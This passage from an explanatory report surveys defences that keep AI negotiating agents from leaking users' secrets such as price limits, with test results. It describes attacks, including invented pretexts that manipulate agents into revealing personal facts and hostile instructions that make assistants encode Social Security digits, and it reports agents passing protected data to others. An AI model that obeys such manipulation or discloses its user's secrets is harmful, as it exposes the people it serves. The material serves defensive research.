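If the ceiling were a public figure such as $10,000, the seller could no longer infer the van buyer's $9,000 limit in this way. But her agent would then offer more than $9,000 in about half of the negotiations that reached the last round.

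## Other defences and the tests of them

Noise protects a price limit poorly because the buyer's agent has to act on the limit. Another approach is to withhold the limit from the agent, which then cannot leak it, however well the seller knows the model.

### Keeping the secret out of the context

Data minimisation means giving an agent only the data its task requires. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) automates this with two language models. The first reads the task and all the user's data, then selects what the task requires. It receives no messages from outside, so an outsider can't manipulate it into selecting more. The second communicates with the outside party and has only the selected data. If it needs more, it has to request it from the user.

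The researchers tested AirGapAgent with 20 invented users, each with 26 personal facts, and tasks such as booking a restaurant. The attacker invented circumstances that seemed to justify disclosure, for instance that aliens would attack the Earth unless the agent revealed the user's age. An ordinary agent protected 94% of the private data without an attack, but only 45% after one such message. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. The model used, Gemini Ultra, is long out of date, but the design should still work with newer models because it does not depend on the second model resisting manipulation.

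Withholding a price limit from an agent is harder than withholding a restaurant customer's age, because the agent needs the limit for its task. In Li and Shi's test, for example, the car seller's agent could not tell whether to accept $11,800 without knowing that its user's minimum was $12,000. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* notes that a deal beyond the limit leaves the user worse off than no deal.

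The van buyer could instead authorize her agent to pay up to $8,500 and have it ask her about anything higher. A seller who extracted that number would hold out for $8,500, which is still $500 below her real limit. But if he refused to go below $8,800, the agent could not close the deal without her. She would have to be available, and a higher offer after the pause would show him that $8,500 had not been her limit.

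She could also separate the decisions from the wording. In *TERMS-Bench*, the opponent is an ordinary program that chooses each price and decides whether to accept. A language model then puts the decision into words, with instructions not to add numbers, deadlines or facts. The design serves to control the experiment, but it could also protect a secret. If the limit X affects the messages M only through the program's decisions A, the data processing inequality gives

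I(X; M) ≤ I(X; A)

A decoder trained on the language model's habits could then recover nothing about the limit beyond what the decisions reveal. This would stop leaks through suppression, since the model would have no limit to suppress. The offers would still leak information about the limit, and the agent would lose some flexibility. For example, it could not decide that a new set of tyres justified paying another $200.

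Keeping limits secret can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides, whichever method they use. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation in which the agents had little information about each other. The seller's agent rejected a final price of 26, which would have given it a gain of 3.6 and the buyer a gain of 0.6. They made no deal, although any price between 22.4 and 26.6 would have benefited both.

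### Controlling what passes between agents

If an agent has to hold a secret, other software can control what the agent sends. Information-flow control labels secret data and everything computed from it, then stops labelled data from reaching anyone without permission. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) describes one such system, FIDES, which blocked every policy violation in a test with malicious instructions hidden in the data.

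Strict labelling would prevent the van buyer's agent from bargaining at all. The model writes every message with the limit in its context, so every message would carry the label. Someone has to decide which information derived from a secret may leave the system, a step security researchers call declassification.

*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make that decision, called Minimum-Necessary Communication. For each kind of exchange, the developer lists possible disclosures, from a full explanation to a bare result. The software sends the least risky one that still lets the recipient do its job. A coordinator arranging a meeting would learn a suitable time, but not that a medical appointment ruled out the others. Each disclosure also has a contract that specifies its recipient, purpose and expiry time, and whether anyone may forward, log or store it.

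The researchers ran 600 tasks with three small open models and measured how much the agents' internal messages helped attackers infer private facts, compared with seeing only the final result. The messages raised the best attacker's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points with free sharing and by 3.5 points with MNC. The agents also completed more tasks with MNC (57% instead of 37%), possibly because short, structured messages are easier for small models to use.

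Most of that privacy gain came from the short messages, because sending only the result, without a contract, also limited the increase to 3.5 points. The contracts restricted how messages could be used after they were sent. Without a contract, the software failed to prevent 99.9% of forbidden uses of the same text, such as forwarding or later retrieval, compared with 0.4% for MNC.

These controls work only on systems the monitoring software covers. The seller's agent runs on his own system, so the buyer's software could not stop it from storing or forwarding what it received. MNC could restrict her agent to sending offers, acceptances and collection dates, but the offers could still depend on her limit.

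Ogundoyin and Ikram's system, RECONS, checks each message for sensitive values that the recipient isn't allowed to see, then encrypts, replaces, rewrites or deletes them. They built it after finding that larger groups of agents spread secrets further. In tests with 485 scenarios, agents added to a group received protected information in up to 52% of cases, although the share of scenarios with any leak stayed at 61% to 63%.

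| Method | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Permitted disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.3% | 94.1% |

RECONS stopped nearly as many leaks as deleting everything did, and it preserved far more useful information. But the last column is based on only 303 permitted disclosures, all from 10 of the 405 test scenarios. It is also hard to interpret, because the paper reports that no permitted disclosures survived when nothing was cleaned, when one would expect nearly all of them to survive.

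The detector had missed over 95% of the values that still leaked. RECONS left 56% of the sensitive information that depends on context, such as a legal strategy, but only 23% of values with a recognisable format, such as account numbers. A detector could easily find "$9,000" in the van buyer's messages, but it would also have to tell whether the number was her limit or an offer.

RECONS is not designed to stop a reader from inferring a secret that the messages do not state. Ogundoyin and Ikram used a general language model to check about 179,000 messages and combinations of messages that did not state the secret, and confirmed no case in which it could be reconstructed. This does not rule out leaks that a specially trained decoder could find, because the decoders that Fairoze and colleagues trained on a particular model's answers found secrets that a general reader missed.

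A fixed reply format can limit inference too, by limiting how many different things an agent can say. Suppose a whole negotiation can produce only m different transcripts and the secret has N equally likely values. The observer can link each transcript to only one guess, so the chance of guessing correctly is at most

m / N

Three yes-or-no answers allow eight possible transcripts. The observer then has at most a 0.08% chance of guessing a four-digit code and a 26% chance of guessing a price limit with 31 possible values. Twelve answers allow 4,096 transcripts, which raises the maximum for the code to 41% and leaves the price limit with no guaranteed protection. The agent would also have to reply at fixed times, because its delays could carry information, and it could no longer ask about the gearbox.

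Asif and Mohammadi Amiri change the agents themselves. They train a chain of agents to minimise

L = L_task + Σ βᵢ · I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ)

L_task is the error on the task, Oᵢ is the output of agent i, Sᵢ is its private information, and βᵢ sets the weight given to privacy. Nobody can calculate the mutual information I exactly for text, so the method trains a second network, a critic, to distinguish real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled pairs. The better the critic does, the more the outputs reveal. Training alternates between improving the critic and improving the agents, much as LCGuard does for caches.

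In a test with medical questions and two agents running on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this defence reduced the estimated leakage by 88%. The agents blocked 81% of attempts to obtain sensitive information, up from 42%, while their success on harmless requests fell from 95% to 89%. With five agents, the share of blocked attempts rose from 21% to 70%.

The critic's estimate is in theory a lower bound on the true leakage, so even when it is low, a better decoder might still find the secret. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which the van buyer doesn't have. And a penalty on all dependence between her limit and her agent's output would discourage the agent from using the limit at all.

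### Checking or changing the output

A simple output filter searches each reply for the secret, but an attacker can have the agent write it in another form. In tests on Social Security numbers, Fairoze and colleagues used hostile instructions that made assistants encode each digit as a number of exclamation marks. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the number unencoded in 69 of 70 trials, so a filter could have caught it. Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote the number unencoded, but it revealed all nine digits in encoded form in 29 of 70 trials.

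More elaborate defences check what a reply might reveal indirectly. Li and colleagues tested three of them against UMPeek, their attack that infers a user's profile from an assistant's choices. PrivacyChecker checks whether the information in a reply is appropriate to share. The theory-of-mind defence, from Patil and colleagues, assesses what the requester could do with the reply. The third defence compares the assistant's choice with the one it would make without the user's profile. It counts the differences as exposure and withholds replies once exposure passes a threshold.

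The table shows the attack's average F1 score after up to 16 follow-up requests, and the assistant's usefulness on two of the four benchmarks. Higher usefulness scores are better, but the two benchmarks measure usefulness differently.

| Defence | Attack score | Share of the undefended score | Usefulness: multiple choice | Usefulness: tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 65% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
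| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Comparison without the profile | 0.19 | About 38% | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The first two defences check each reply separately, so UMPeek could still combine evidence from several replies that each seemed harmless. The third protected the profile best, but no threshold both stopped the attack and kept the assistant as useful as it was without a defence. Most of its protection came from the comparison itself. Surprisingly, keeping a running total of exposure added little, since the attack score in a smaller test was 0.18 with the total and 0.19 without it.

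In the van sale, that comparison would count the limit's intended effect as exposure. An agent that knows the limit is $9,000 refuses $9,200, while one without a limit might accept.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models so that their outputs hardly vary with the protected value. For any two possible secrets x and x′ and any harmless request q, the probability of a reply y should satisfy

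P(y | q, x) ≈ P(y | q, x′)

Developers can list all the possible values of a short numeric code. They could then train a model to write its secret number as often as any other, which would remove the gap that suppression creates. They would also have to check other features of the replies, since even reply length revealed one-digit secrets on GPT-5.4.

When a secret is free text, nobody can list all the alternatives to it. If the secret is that the buyer starts a new job on Monday, the model might have to write the same messages as it would for a buyer who is moving house, has just had a baby or is in no hurry. It would also have to treat every paraphrase and related clue the same way. Fairoze and colleagues say that training on many examples might generalise to new secrets, but have not tested this. They also leave open how well simpler changes, such as making all replies the same length,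 would work.

### Computing a deal without showing the limits

The buyer and seller could instead submit their limits to a system that reveals only the result. One option is a secure processor, which has a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot normally read. The processor can prove to outsiders which program is running there. Both agents could bargain inside this area, and the program could erase everything except the agreed price. The users would have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted data from such processors through side channels.

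A trusted mediating model could also receive both limits and propose a price, with the limits erased afterwards. After the conversation ended, the provider would also have to delete its logs and any stored KV cache, and keep the conversation out of future training data.

Xu and colleagues tested a trusted broker that does the private calculation and returns only a permitted result or a failure code. Their 400 tasks included many that agents could not complete by sending only a result.

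| Method | Tasks completed | Forbidden disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Free sharing | 87% | 58% |
| MNC | 68% | 4% |
| MNC with a limit on total risk and a broker | 80% | 2% |

The broker did worse in the main test of 600 tasks. Adding it to the version with a limit on total risk reduced the success rate from 47% to 38%, partly because the other agents often failed to use its results. Runs with the broker also took 41% longer than runs with free sharing.

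Secure multi-party computation needs no single trusted party. Each side splits its number into shares that look random. For example, the buyer could write $9,000 as 64,217 + 44,783, in arithmetic that wraps around to zero at 100,000, and send the two shares to separate computers. Neither share reveals anything about her limit unless the computers' owners combine them. The computers can add numbers in this form, and can compare them using more elaborate protocols. Andrew Yao described such a comparison in 1982, for two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Comparing two price limits is quick, but running a large language model this way is far slower than running it normally.

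All these methods hide the inputs, but the agreed price can still reveal them. Suppose the system sets the price halfway between the two limits, at $8,250. The seller knows that his own limit was $7,500, so he can calculate the buyer's:

2 × 8,250 − 7,500 = 9,000

He learns this too late for this sale, but he could use it the next time they trade. A system that reported only whether a deal was possible would reveal less. But a seller who could run it repeatedly with invented minimums could find her limit among 31 values in at most five runs, so the system would have to allow each pair only one run.

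The system could also draw a price at random between $7,000 and $10,000 and complete the sale only if both limits allow it. The seller would then learn at most whether the buyer's limit was above or below that price. But the sale would go through only half the time, when the price fell between $7,500 and $9,000.

Neither side gains by lying when the price is random, whereas under the halfway rule a buyer who claimed a limit of $8,500 would pay $8,000 instead of $8,250. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no rule can secure every mutually beneficial sale without an outside subsidy when people can misstate their limits and are free to walk away.

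### Using a different model from the other side

The van buyer could choose an agent that runs on a different model from the seller's. This would do little to protect her text messages, because the seller can buy access to her model, and a decoder trained on another model may still partly work. A rare or privately fine-tuned model would make it harder for the seller to prepare a decoder, since the seller might be unable to query that model.

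Choosing a model that leaks less probably helps more than choosing one that is merely different. For instance, decoders usually recovered four-digit secrets from Opus 4.6 but failed to recover them from GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. Models also differ in how often they disclose information outright. When Ogundoyin and Ikram enlarged the groups of agents, agents running on GPT-5-mini passed protected information to the added agents in 57% to 66% of scenarios, compared with 9% to 12% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

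The software that connects the agents made an even larger difference. With the same model throughout, protected information leaked in 43% of recorded events under the AutoGen framework and in 0.3% under Google ADK.

Using different models gives strong protection when agents exchange raw caches, as long as nobody translates the caches. It does not change what the buyer's offers reveal or stop timing probes on a shared prompt cache.
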